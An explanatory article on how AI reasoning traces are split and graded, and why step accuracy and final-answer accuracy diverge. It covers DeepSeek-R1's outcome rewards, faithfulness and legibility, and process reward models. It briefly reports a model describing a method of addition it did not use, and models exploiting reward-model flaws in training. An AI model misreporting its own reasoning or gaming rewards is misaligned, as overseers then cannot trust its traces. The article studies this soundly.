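# Step accuracy in AI reasoning: how written steps are graded, and why they can be wrong when the answer is right

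## Right steps, right answers and honest accounts of reasoning

Given a hard problem, most current AI language models write out some working before they state an answer. Step accuracy is the share of steps in that working that a grader marks correct. Benchmarks more often report final-answer accuracy, the share of problems on which the model's last answer matches the reference answer. The two measures can differ because a model can write a wrong step and still give the right answer.

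A model's trace, also called a chain of thought, is the intermediate reasoning text it writes before its final answer. A summary of the trace is a different text, so grading the summary is not grading the trace. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Position*, using two models as examples. OpenAI's o1 hides its trace and sometimes shows users a tidied summary, while DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows the full trace, which often runs for pages even on simple problems.

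A step is a unit of a trace that a grader marks separately, such as a sentence, a numbered line or a computation. The choice of unit affects the score, and a trace can contain a great many units. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) split traces from a small model in its thinking mode at blank lines and got hundreds of steps per answer, sometimes more than a thousand.

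### Why models write steps

Models write out steps because doing so improves their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed this by changing only the prompt. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Given an example with only the answer, the model replied 27. When the example included the working, the model wrote 23 - 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Eight such worked examples were enough for Google's PaLM 540B to beat all earlier systems on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

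They also tested why the steps helped. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of steps, or wrote the steps after the answer, its accuracy stayed close to what it had been with no steps. So the gain seems to depend on meaningful text that comes before the answer. But these results are about average accuracy, and don't show whether the steps in any particular trace led to its answer.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the gain. A model produces each token with one pass through its network, which has a fixed number of layers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that one pass therefore cannot carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. Writing tokens gets around this limit because the model can write down a partial result and read it back on the next pass. The paper cites a proof that, in an idealized setting, a transformer (the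 standard network design) can simulate a computer program for as many steps as it writes tokens.

A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write long traces on problems that take several steps. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, with a published account of its training.

### What the training of DeepSeek-R1 rewards

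That training relies on reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. An outcome reward depends on the final answer, not on whether the steps are correct.

The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1. Its reward, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), has two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part checks the final answer by comparing it with the known solution of a mathematics problem or running code on test cases. The format part checks that the reasoning sits between tags. DeepSeek-AI presents the tags as an aid to interpretability, but they only mark where the reasoning begins and ends.

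For each question the model writes 16 outputs, and the training algorithm compares each output's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes outputs with positive $A_i$ more likely and those with negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose all 16 outputs use the tags, so the format reward cancels, and 4 of them end in the right answer. The mean accuracy reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each output with the right answer has an $A_i$ of about +1.73, and each of the others has about -0.58.

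Now let the question be how many pens there are in 3 boxes of 12 pens plus 4 loose pens. The answer is 40. One output contains these two steps:

> 3 x 12 = 34; 34 + 4 = 40

Both steps are wrong, because 3 × 12 is 36 and 34 + 4 is 38. But the first result is 2 too low and the second step adds 2 too many, so the errors cancel and the answer is right. This output gets +1.73, the same as an output that multiplies and adds correctly.

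DeepSeek could also have used a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a trace. It decided against using any neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, in its experience, large-scale training teaches a model to exploit their flaws, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power. DeepSeek reported that with the simple reward, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

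But R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the company added a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It also added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which it kept even though performance fell slightly. Later in training, it used a helpfulness reward based only on the final summary and a safety reward based on whether the whole response contained harmful content. None of these rewards depends on whether a step is correct.

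The steps may still usually be correct. On a hard problem, correct steps may be the easiest way to reach a correct answer, in which case an outcome reward indirectly favours them. Kambhampati and colleagues note, however, that the reward cannot guarantee correct steps. How often R1's steps are correct has to be measured.

### Valid, faithful, legible

Someone who calls a trace "good reasoning" may mean any of three separate things: that it is correct, that it is an honest account of how the model got its answer, or that it is easy to read.

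Trace validity is a yes-or-no verdict on whether every step is correct and the steps lead to the stated answer. Nwadike and colleagues recommend checking it mechanically where possible, for instance by redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, and consider grading against a rubric weaker evidence. These checks need only the problem and the text of the trace.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is much harder to establish because it concerns the network as well as the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can measure it directly, since researchers cannot yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. Nwadike and colleagues describe an indirect test, which is to change a step that ought to matter and see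 whether the answer changes.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) break faithfulness into four conditions: the steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the trace must include every critical factor, and the reasoning must be sound. The soundness condition fits badly with the other three, and they hedge it themselves, because a model can reason incorrectly. A trace that accurately records the model's mistake is faithful even though it is invalid.

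Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a trace. Emmons and colleagues score it from 0 to 4 and state that the score does not measure whether the reasoning is correct. The score depends on the reader. For example, a trace written entirely in a different language from the question scores 0.

The pens problem can show each property without the other two:

- Valid only. An English speaker asks the question, and the model writes 3 x 12 = 36 and 36 + 4 = 40 as sentences in Chinese. Every step is correct. But the problem was in the training data, the network retrieved 40 from there, and the steps had no effect on the answer.
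- Faithful only. The network really does multiply 3 by 12 and get 34, then adds 4 and outputs 38. The trace contains those same operations, in the same order, as a jumble of fragments that no reader could decode.
- Legible only. The trace explains in plain English that three twelves are 34 and that 34 plus 4 is 40, while the 40 came from the training data.

Real traces usually have some of these qualities and lack others. The small models that Wei and colleagues tried wrote chains of thought that were fluent but illogical. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which a model's text was correct and readable but unfaithful. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near those two. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.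 Strictly speaking, this was an explanation after the fact and not a trace, but a grader checking it for correctness would have found no errors.

The legibility of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is unsettled, and it is a separate question from whether the steps are correct. Emmons and colleagues had another language model grade R1's traces on hard benchmarks, counting only problems that R1 got right. The average legibility was 99.2% of the maximum. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, by contrast, reports that R1 often writes nonsensical phrases and random words before a perfectly coherent final response. That result may not be robust, since one commenter on *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, a note on a rerun of the study's code, describes similar difficulties in reproducing it for R1. Definitions of legibility also differ. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning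 Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measure it by how well a weaker model can pick up a trace partway and finish the problem.

### The four-cell table

Validity and final-answer correctness are both yes-or-no, so any trace falls into one of four cells. The table below shows one trace for the pens problem in each cell where a trace is possible.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
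| Valid trace | 3 x 12 = 36; 36 + 4 = 40 | (none, if the reference answer is right) |
| Invalid trace | 3 x 12 = 34; 34 + 4 = 40 | 3 x 12 = 34; 34 + 4 = 38 |

The top right cell is empty by definition. Correct steps that lead to the stated answer make that answer correct, unless the reference answer is mistaken or the question has more than one defensible answer. In the bottom row, the trace with the wrong answer gets the higher step accuracy if a grader checks each sum by itself. The trace that ends in 38 has one correct step out of two, because 34 plus 4 is 38, while the trace that ends in 40 has none. A different scoring rule could change this result.

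Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 traces from three leading models on 79 very hard physics questions, and labelled the answer and the first false step separately. They found 130 traces with a right answer and no error, 83 with a wrong answer and an error, and 24 with a right answer and an error. No trace had a wrong answer without an error, but establishing this required checking the reference answers, since a faulty one can make a correct trace look wrong. Of the 99 questions they reviewed closely, 16 had come with a faulty reference answer.

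About 16% of the right answers (24 of 154) followed reasoning with a mistake in it. This figure is uncertain because the lead author decided the label for 16 of those 24 traces.

A model can reach the right answer despite wrong steps in several ways. Errors can cancel, as with the pens. An error can also be harmless. In one trace from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the model adds 7 to the wrong quantity, but the wrong quantity and the right one are both 0, so the later steps are unaffected. A model can also write an error and then not use it. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which a model calculates the long side of a right triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then a few lines later uses 13 to add up the perimeter without mentioning the correction.

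These traces all belong in the same cell, but they may differ in faithfulness. The misplaced 7 could be exactly what the network computed. The triangle trace cannot be a complete account of how the model got its answer, since anyone who followed its steps literally would get a different perimeter. The pens trace could record two real slips that happened to cancel, or the model could have remembered the answer 40 and written some arithmetic before it.

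### How step accuracy came to stand for transparency

People have hoped that traces offer a view into the model since chain-of-thought prompting was introduced. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question. They also read 50 traces that had led to right answers on GSM8K and judged the reasoning correct in all but two. That result gave little reason to worry that right answers might come with wrong steps.

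In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often models reach right answers through wrong steps. They considered this a safety concern because a bad trace is easy to filter out when the answer is wrong, but much harder when the answer is right. They compared a model trained on final answers alone with one trained to imitate solutions that people had written. The two gave wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. Among their right answers, human graders found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the first model's traces and 11.4% of the second's. The graders disagreed enough that the ranges overlap, so the difference is suggestive at best.

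Some months later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) released about 800,000 human labels on individual steps and linked step grading to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They argued that feedback on steps encourages a model to follow a process that humans endorse, which makes interpretable reasoning more likely. That may be true, but they did not test it. They used the step labels to train a grader and measured how well it picked out solutions with right final answers.

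Traces are attractive as a way to study a model's reasoning because they are already in sentences, whereas other methods of looking inside a network yield numbers that someone must interpret. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such text "pre-interpreted" and says that in the best case it could serve as a log of the system's thoughts, but cites evidence that it often misstates the model's reasons. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and in 21.7% of them the method or a safety claim depended on traces being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

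Concluding that a model is transparent because its step accuracy is high requires two assumptions. The first is that correct steps go with correct answers, which Kambhampati and colleagues find is assumed throughout the field, mostly without being stated. The second is that when steps are correct and lead to the answer, they are the steps that produced it. The pens trace casts doubt on both assumptions, because it contains two wrong sums but gives the right answer, and the reader can't tell from the trace where the 40 came from.

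## How a trace is split into steps and scored

A step accuracy score depends on where one step ends and the next begins, what makes a step correct, who or what marks it, and how the marks combine into one number. There is no standard for these choices. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) surveyed the field in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* and found that even its basic terms vary from paper to paper. A score of 75% may therefore measure different things in different papers.

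### Splitting the trace

The simplest way to split a trace is to cut it at line breaks or punctuation. Most researchers put a boundary at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) cuts at every full stop and semicolon. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) cuts at markers such as "Step 1:" when a model writes them and at blank lines otherwise.

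Rules like these take little compute and give the same result every time. But they depend on layout, which a model learns from its training data, so two models with the same reasoning can produce different numbers of steps. *StepWiser* (2025) adds that these splits can separate an explanation from its equation, so one logical step counts as two.

The effect on the score can be large. Suppose a model answers the pens question in one paragraph:

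> There are 3 boxes. Each box holds 12 pens. So the boxes hold 34 pens. With the 4 loose pens, that makes 38.

If each sentence counts as a step, and the grader accepts 34 as the starting point for the last one, three of the four steps are correct, and the score is 75%. If only computations count as steps, one of the two is correct, and the score is 50%. If the whole paragraph counts as one step, the score is 0%.

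Lightman and colleagues avoided the problem by training their model to put each step on its own line. Someone grading the traces that DeepSeek-R1 already writes can't do that.

Another language model can split the trace instead. The splitting prompt in *SCOPE-RL* (2026) requires one reasoning action per step and forbids merging similar steps, tidying the reasoning or judging it. But it also tells the model to describe what is happening at each moment, so the grader may be scoring a paraphrase of the trace. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) has a stricter prompt, which requires that the steps reproduce the original trace exactly when joined, and a program can check this. *Reasoning Jury* decided against using a model to split traces because the boundaries shift between runs and the model may alter the text.

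All of these methods produce a list of steps, which doesn't show which ones the answer rests on. A graph can show this. In *DAG-Math*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) prompt models to write every step in three parts: a justification, the numbers of the earlier steps it relies on, and a single conclusion. Each conclusion becomes a node, with an arrow to it from every step it relies on. They grade the solution that the model presents to the user, not the thinking before it, where they expect dead ends and self-correction. Their results therefore apply to something closer to a summary than a trace.

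### What counts as a correct step

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria used to grade steps into four groups: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. A step is grounded if it agrees with the information in the question, so a step that puts 13 pens in each box fails if the question gives a different number. A step is valid if it has no errors in logic or calculation, which rules out 3 x 12 = 34. It is coherent if everything it needs has already appeared. In their example, "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails because the trace never explained where the 42 came from. A step has utility if it helps to reach the right answer.

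A step can meet one criterion and fail another. If someone deletes a line from a correct solution, the next line is still valid, since it follows from the question, but it is no longer coherent. Coherence is the most subjective of the four criteria. Lee and Hockenmaier mention two sets of annotations that disagree about whether an explanation needs the step "A part of something is present in that something".

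Some graders count a step as valid only if it follows from the earlier steps, while others require only that it not contradict them. In mathematics, validity usually means that the calculation or inference is correct.

Grading instructions often mix the criteria. Labellers for Lightman and colleagues gave a step a negative mark unless it was appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. *VersaPRM* (2025) also marks a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort, but it accepts a logical attempt that leads in the wrong direction. Under both sets of instructions, a correct step can fail because it skips a page of algebra.

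ReasonEval, the method that Xia and colleagues propose, keeps correctness and usefulness apart. A trained model gives each step three probabilities: that it is positive (correct and helpful), neutral (correct but no progress) or negative (wrong). Two scores follow:

$$S_{\text{validity}} = p_{\text{positive}} + p_{\text{neutral}} \qquad S_{\text{redundancy}} = p_{\text{neutral}}$$

A step with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 has a validity of 0.9 and a redundancy of 0.7, so it is probably true but unnecessary. Steps that restate the question often get similar scores.

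*DAG-Math* calls a solution "logically closed" if each conclusion except the final one is used in a later step, a criterion that is easy to mistake for correctness. A logically closed solution counts as "perfect reasoning" if its answer is also right. On problems from AIME 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly 52.4% of the time without its thinking mode, but only 17.0% of its solutions counted as perfect reasoning. With thinking turned on, the figures were 64.0% and 35.9%.

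The gap is large, but it doesn't mean the other solutions contain false steps. By this definition, the pens solution with two wrong sums counts as perfect, because 40 is the right answer and the step that reaches it uses the 34. A solution with no errors doesn't count as perfect if it includes even one fact that no later step uses.

A grader also has to decide how to score a step that builds on an earlier mistake. A judging prompt in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) includes a worked example about finding 15% of 80. Step 1 converts 15% to 0.15, step 2 multiplies 0.15 by 80 and gets 120 instead of 12, and step 3 concludes that the answer is 120. The example marks both steps 2 and 3 as wrong, since step 3 repeats the error. A similar prompt in *PRMBench* (2025) includes an instruction to evaluate each step independently. A judge who took that literally could mark step 3 as correct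 because it follows from step 2, which would raise the share of correct steps from one third to two thirds.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) argues that after an error, the correctness of any single later step is not well defined. It therefore labels each prefix (the trace up to a given step) by whether it contains an error. If one prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too.

This works for a solution that never recovers from its first mistake, but reasoning models often recover. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two rules for such cases. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on an earlier mistake is also wrong. Under "error cessation", a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach.

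### Where the marks come from

Human labellers marked the steps in PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. It covers about 75,000 solutions by a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to 12,000 competition mathematics problems. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one route. To join the project, they had to match the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. For nearly all of the data, they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step.

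In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions reach the right answer. Neither figure reflects how GPT-4 normally reasoned, because the researchers deliberately picked wrong solutions that looked convincing, and the labels mostly leave out steps after the first error.

A grader can also compare a trace with a reference solution. This gives two possible scores:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct steps in the trace}}{\text{all steps in the trace}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference steps that the trace covers}}{\text{all reference steps}}$$

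Step accuracy is a form of precision. If a model correctly writes two of the five steps in a reference solution and then stops, its precision is 100% and its recall is 40%. Recall falls when steps are missing, but it can also fall when a model solves the problem another way. Xia and colleagues consider any single reference solution unreliable for this reason. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the problem by listing only the steps they consider essential and accepting paraphrases. A judge given only the final answer still agreed better with their human scorers than one given the reference steps. They suggest that the reference made the judge less flexible about other valid solutions.

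When a problem has a formal structure, a program can grade the steps. The parser in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* works on artificial arithmetic problems, such as counting the organs of the animals in a forest. It finds the first mistake and marks that step and every later one as wrong. Researchers have built similar checkers for mazes. Lee and Hockenmaier note that this approach may not extend beyond arithmetic word problems to other mathematics, where solutions are hard to express as a simple graph.

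A process reward model replaces human markers and can grade steps written in ordinary text. The one Lightman and colleagues trained reads a solution and, at the end of each step, predicts which label a person would give. The step's score is the predicted probability of a positive label. The model in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) is similar. It receives the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and outputs the probability of a word that means "correct".

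The meaning of this probability depends on the labels used in training. Human labels are expensive, so many researchers use a Monte Carlo method. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. Yang and colleagues used eight attempts per step, and labelling nearly a million steps took about 23,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. When they had two models complete the same solutions, the resulting labels matched for only 79% of the steps.

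In a long trace, the model may make a wrong step and later correct it. The attempt still ends in the right answer, so the Monte Carlo method counts the wrong step as correct, a problem that *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to fix. In Lee and Hockenmaier's terms, the method measures a step's utility, not its validity. A reward model trained on these labels learns partly to predict whether the final answer will be right. Its step scores would then correlate with final-answer accuracy even if it were poor at recognizing false statements.

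The remaining option is an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model given grading instructions. It may give a verdict on the whole trace, look for the first error, or mark the steps one by one. *PRMBench*, for example, has the judge give each step a validity score between -1 and +1 and a separate redundancy score.

Step scores can depend on whether the judge is given the right answer. In one of Zheng and colleagues' prompts, the judge marks every step and then compares the solution's answer with the reference. If the answers differ, the judge has to recheck its marks, because it may have missed an error. This is a sensible way to find errors, but traces with right answers don't get a second check, so some of the correlation between step accuracy and correct answers would come from the grading procedure.

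### Combining the marks

Let $v_i$ be 1 if step $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, let $N$ be the number of steps, and let $k$ be the position of the first wrong step. Three common ways to get a single score are:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \qquad \text{all steps correct} = \prod_{i=1}^{N} v_i \qquad \text{share before first error} = \frac{k-1}{N}$$

The mean of the step scores is step accuracy. The all-steps-correct rule gives 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise, and it amounts to trace validity as long as the steps also lead to the stated answer. The share of steps before the first error is 1 if there is no error. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a training method that uses this share. In this method, OpenAI's o1 finds the first wrong step in each attempt that ends in a wrong answer, and the reward depends on how much of the attempt came before that step.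 An attempt with a right answer gets the full reward even if some of its steps are wrong.

A process reward model gives probabilities $p_i$ and not yes-or-no marks, so researchers usually take the lowest one or multiply them all:

$$\text{minimum} = \min(p_1, \dots, p_N) \qquad \text{product} = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

The product of the step scores is meant to be the probability that every step is correct. It falls as a trace gets longer, even if the steps are just as good. If each step has a 0.99 probability of being correct, the product is 0.92 for 8 steps and 0.05 for 300, while the minimum is 0.99 in both cases. Lightman and colleagues acknowledged that the product is slightly biased against longer solutions, but this made little difference in their 2023 results. When they used the scores to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, the product led to a right answer 78.2% of the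 time and the minimum 77.6%. Those solutions were short, but for a trace with hundreds of steps, the product would be close to zero almost regardless of quality.

Xia and colleagues take the minimum of the step scores, because one bad step is enough to make a solution invalid and an average can hide it. They report that the minimum was much better at detecting errors than the arithmetic or geometric mean. The size of the advantage is uncertain, though, because their figures for the minimum and the arithmetic mean are identical to figures they give elsewhere for other comparisons.

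A researcher also has to choose how low the minimum must be to count as an error. Xia and colleagues counted a solution as containing an error if its lowest validity score was under 0.25. Among solutions with right answers, the share containing an error fell as final-answer accuracy rose across ten models, but levelled off at about 20%. Two versions of a model called WizardMath answered 18.7% and 31.0% of problems correctly, yet the shares of those right-answer solutions with an error were almost the same, at 16.5% and 16.7%.

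These shares would be higher with a cutoff of 0.5, which the same researchers used when they compared ReasonEval with other graders. They chose 0.25 partly by having people check the solutions of two models. The human and automatic figures for those models are close (29.2% and 29.8% for one, 28.3% and 31.3% for the other), but this agreement is weak evidence for the method because the human checks helped set the cutoff.

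### A trace with a withdrawn attempt

The choice of rule matters most when a model changes its mind. Here is an eight-step trace for the pens problem, in which steps 3 and 4 are a wrong attempt that the model withdraws at step 5:

> 1. There are 3 boxes of 12 pens.
> 2. There are also 4 loose pens.
> 3. So each box has 12 + 4 = 16 pens.
> 4. That makes 3 x 16 = 48 pens.
> 5. Wait, the loose pens are not in the boxes, so 48 is wrong.
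> 6. The boxes hold 3 x 12 = 36 pens.
> 7. Adding the loose pens gives 36 + 4 = 40.
> 8. The answer is 40.

Under the rules of Yang and colleagues, step 3 is wrong, step 4 is wrong because it builds on step 3, and the other six are correct. The score can still be almost anything:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 correct out of 8 | 75% |
| All steps correct | at least one is wrong | 0 |
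| Share before the first error | 2 out of 8 | 25% |
| Mean, with withdrawn steps dropped | 6 correct out of 6 | 100% |

Other grading choices also change the score. If the grader checks each step by itself, step 4 might pass because 3 x 16 is 48, which would raise the mean to 87.5%. If the grader marks everything after the first error as wrong, the mean falls to 25%. If a process reward model gave each correct step 0.95 and each wrong step 0.10, the minimum of the step scores would be 0.10 and their product about 0.007.

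All three scores are calculated correctly. Zero is the right score if the question is whether the model ever wrote something false, and 100% if it is whether the argument the model settled on is sound. The 75% measures how much of the text is correct, which is less obviously useful because it would be the same if the two wrong steps had come at the end and produced a wrong answer.

### Why long traces make the choice decisive

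This mattered less for older models, which wrote short solutions and, according to Yang and colleagues, could not reflect on their own work, so there was little withdrawn material to drop. A reasoning model may write hundreds of steps and withdraw earlier ones many times. In a 300-step trace with one error, the mean step score is 99.7% and the all-steps-correct score is 0. If each step independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, only about 5% of 300-step traces would have no errors.

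Yang and colleagues tested how existing process reward models handle self-correction. They assembled two sets of solutions with right answers, one with no wrong steps and one with wrong steps that the model writing the solution later corrected. The table shows how often each reward model accepted the solutions as correct.

| Process reward model | No wrong steps | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
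| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Whether the lower figures are a failure of the reward models depends on whether a solution with a corrected error should count as correct. Yang and colleagues treat them as a failure, but under the all-steps-correct rule, the model that rejected 73% of these solutions did best.

Dropping withdrawn steps before scoring is difficult because it's often hard to tell which steps a model has withdrawn for good. Step 5 in our example plainly rejects the 48, but real traces are less clear. *ARBOR* (2026), which tracks where long traces go wrong, reports that models often go back to a branch they had dropped, at rates from about 20% on some tasks to about 70% on others. An abandoned branch may also be right. Between a sixth and a third of the failed traces contained a complete correct solution,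 which the model then left for another attempt. Dropping abandoned steps could remove that solution from the trace.

Withdrawn steps can also affect what comes after them. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert traces from ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, into graphs and flag the nodes that belonged to abandoned attempts. They call the flagged share the failed-step fraction:

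$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{nodes in abandoned attempts}}{\text{all nodes}}$$

For the eight-step trace, the fraction is 2/8, or 25%, if each step is a node. The study used 16 traces per question to compare attempts at the same question and avoid mistaking a hard question for bad reasoning. For all ten models, in both mathematics and science, traces with a lower fraction were more likely to end in the right answer.

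Feng and colleagues stress that a "failed" step is one the model abandoned, not necessarily an incorrect one, so the failed-step fraction is not simply one minus step accuracy. A trace can have a wrong answer with no failed steps. But when they edited the abandoned attempts out of traces that had led to wrong answers, accuracy rose substantially, which suggests that the models were still influenced by attempts they had given up. Dropping abandoned steps therefore makes sense for judging the final argument, but those steps may have helped determine the answer.

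The timing of withdrawals may also matter. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 AIME traces from the small model Qwen3-8B. A single early correction was often compatible with correct reasoning, while traces with wrong answers more often had serious reversals that kept occurring and clustered late. The mean and the minimum both ignore the order of the steps, so neither can capture this difference in timing.

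### ReasoningMath-Plus

ReasoningMath-Plus, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba published in February 2026, takes the order of steps into account. They report that its process score is lower than final-answer accuracy and conclude that grading only the answers makes models look more reliable than they are. How strongly the result supports that conclusion depends on the scoring rule.

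The benchmark has 150 problems, each with a list of 2 to 10 essential steps. Fourteen models, among them DeepSeek-R1, wrote one solution to each problem. The prompt asked for free-form thinking first, then numbered reasoning steps, then an answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro marked the reasoning steps against the list, and a fixed formula turned its marks into a score out of 10:

$$S = \max\left(0,\ \frac{10}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i - P_{\text{length}} - P_{\text{first error}}\right)$$

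The first term is the mean. The length penalty is $4re^{r}$, up to a maximum of 3 points, where $r$ is the difference between the number of steps in the solution and the number in the reference, divided by the number in the reference. This penalty is 50% larger if the solution is too short. The first-error penalty is 5 points if the first error is at step 1, shrinks if it comes later, and is zero if it comes after step 25. Zheng and colleagues also report a "holistic" score that weights $S$ at 70% and whether the answer is right at 30%.

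| Score out of 10 | Best model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer accuracy | 5.8 | 4.74 |
| Holistic score | 5.14 | 4.36 |
| Process score alone | 4.89 | about 4.2 |

The average for final answers comes from the 996 correct answers among 2,100 solutions, and the average process score follows from the other two averages. In their summary, Zheng and colleagues compare the best accuracy, 5.8, with the average holistic score, 4.36, which makes the gap look bigger than it is. The gap is about 0.7 points between the best scores and about 0.4 points between the averages.

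Those differences exist only because of the penalties, which take 2.7 to 3.2 points off the models' scores. Without them, the best process score would be above 7.5, well over the best final-answer accuracy. Zheng and colleagues also trained a process reward model that uses a plain mean, and it gave the models scores between 6.58 and 8.50 on the same benchmark. So the same solutions can have a process score below or above their final-answer accuracy, depending on how the marks are combined.

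Penalizing an early error is defensible, since it can spoil everything that follows. The length penalty is harder to defend as a measure of correctness. If the reference has five steps and a model writes eight, $r$ is 0.6 and the formula gives a penalty of about 4.4, which the cap reduces to 3. A solution with eight correct steps therefore scores 7 out of 10. Adding the penalties brought the reward model's scores slightly closer to human ones, raising the correlation from 0.604 to 0.633. But the human scorers were also told to deduct points for early errors and repetition, so some of this agreement comes from using similar criteria.

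The penalties also affect the count of what Zheng and colleagues call "lucky guesses". Of the 996 solutions with right answers, 66 (6.6%) had a process score of 3 or less, and they interpret these as failures of reasoning. Some may be, but a solution could also count as a lucky guess when the model found its own mistake and worked out the answer correctly. Suppose a model wrote the eight-step pens trace as its numbered solution, and the reference had five steps. The solution would start with 7.5 points and lose 3 for length, and the penalty for an error at step 3 would probably take it below 3.

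## What correlation to expect between step accuracy and correct answers

The correlation between correct steps and correct answers can run from -1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. A value well below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the steps have little to do with the answer, because the correlation can be low even if every wrong answer comes from a wrong step. It can also be well above zero when steps and answers are unrelated.

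### If every step has to be right

The simplest model treats a trace as a chain of $N$ steps. Each step is correct with the same probability $p$, regardless of the others, and the answer is right if and only if all the steps are correct. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the result from these assumptions:

$$P(\text{right answer}) = p^N$$

At $p = 0.95$ and 20 steps, all the steps are correct 36% of the time. Small changes in $p$ matter a great deal in long traces. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the length at which the chance of success falls to a given level $s$:

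$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a 50% chance of success, this gives about 14 steps at $p = 0.95$, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the model to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If each move has a 5% chance of error, the predicted chance of solving the puzzle is 70% for three disks (7 moves), 20% for five (31 moves) and 0.1% for seven (127 moves).

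In this model, trace validity and final-answer correctness always agree. Step accuracy doesn't track the answer as closely, because a trace with one wrong step scores higher than a trace with five, although both fail. The correlation between a trace's share of correct steps and whether its answer is right works out as:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{N(1-p)\,p^N}{p\,(1-p^N)}}$$

For 20 steps at $p = 0.95$, $r$ is 0.77. For 100 steps it is 0.18, because fewer than 1% of the traces succeed and most of the variation in step accuracy is between traces that fail. So a correlation of 0.18 is possible even when a single wrong step always makes the answer wrong.

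### When errors cluster

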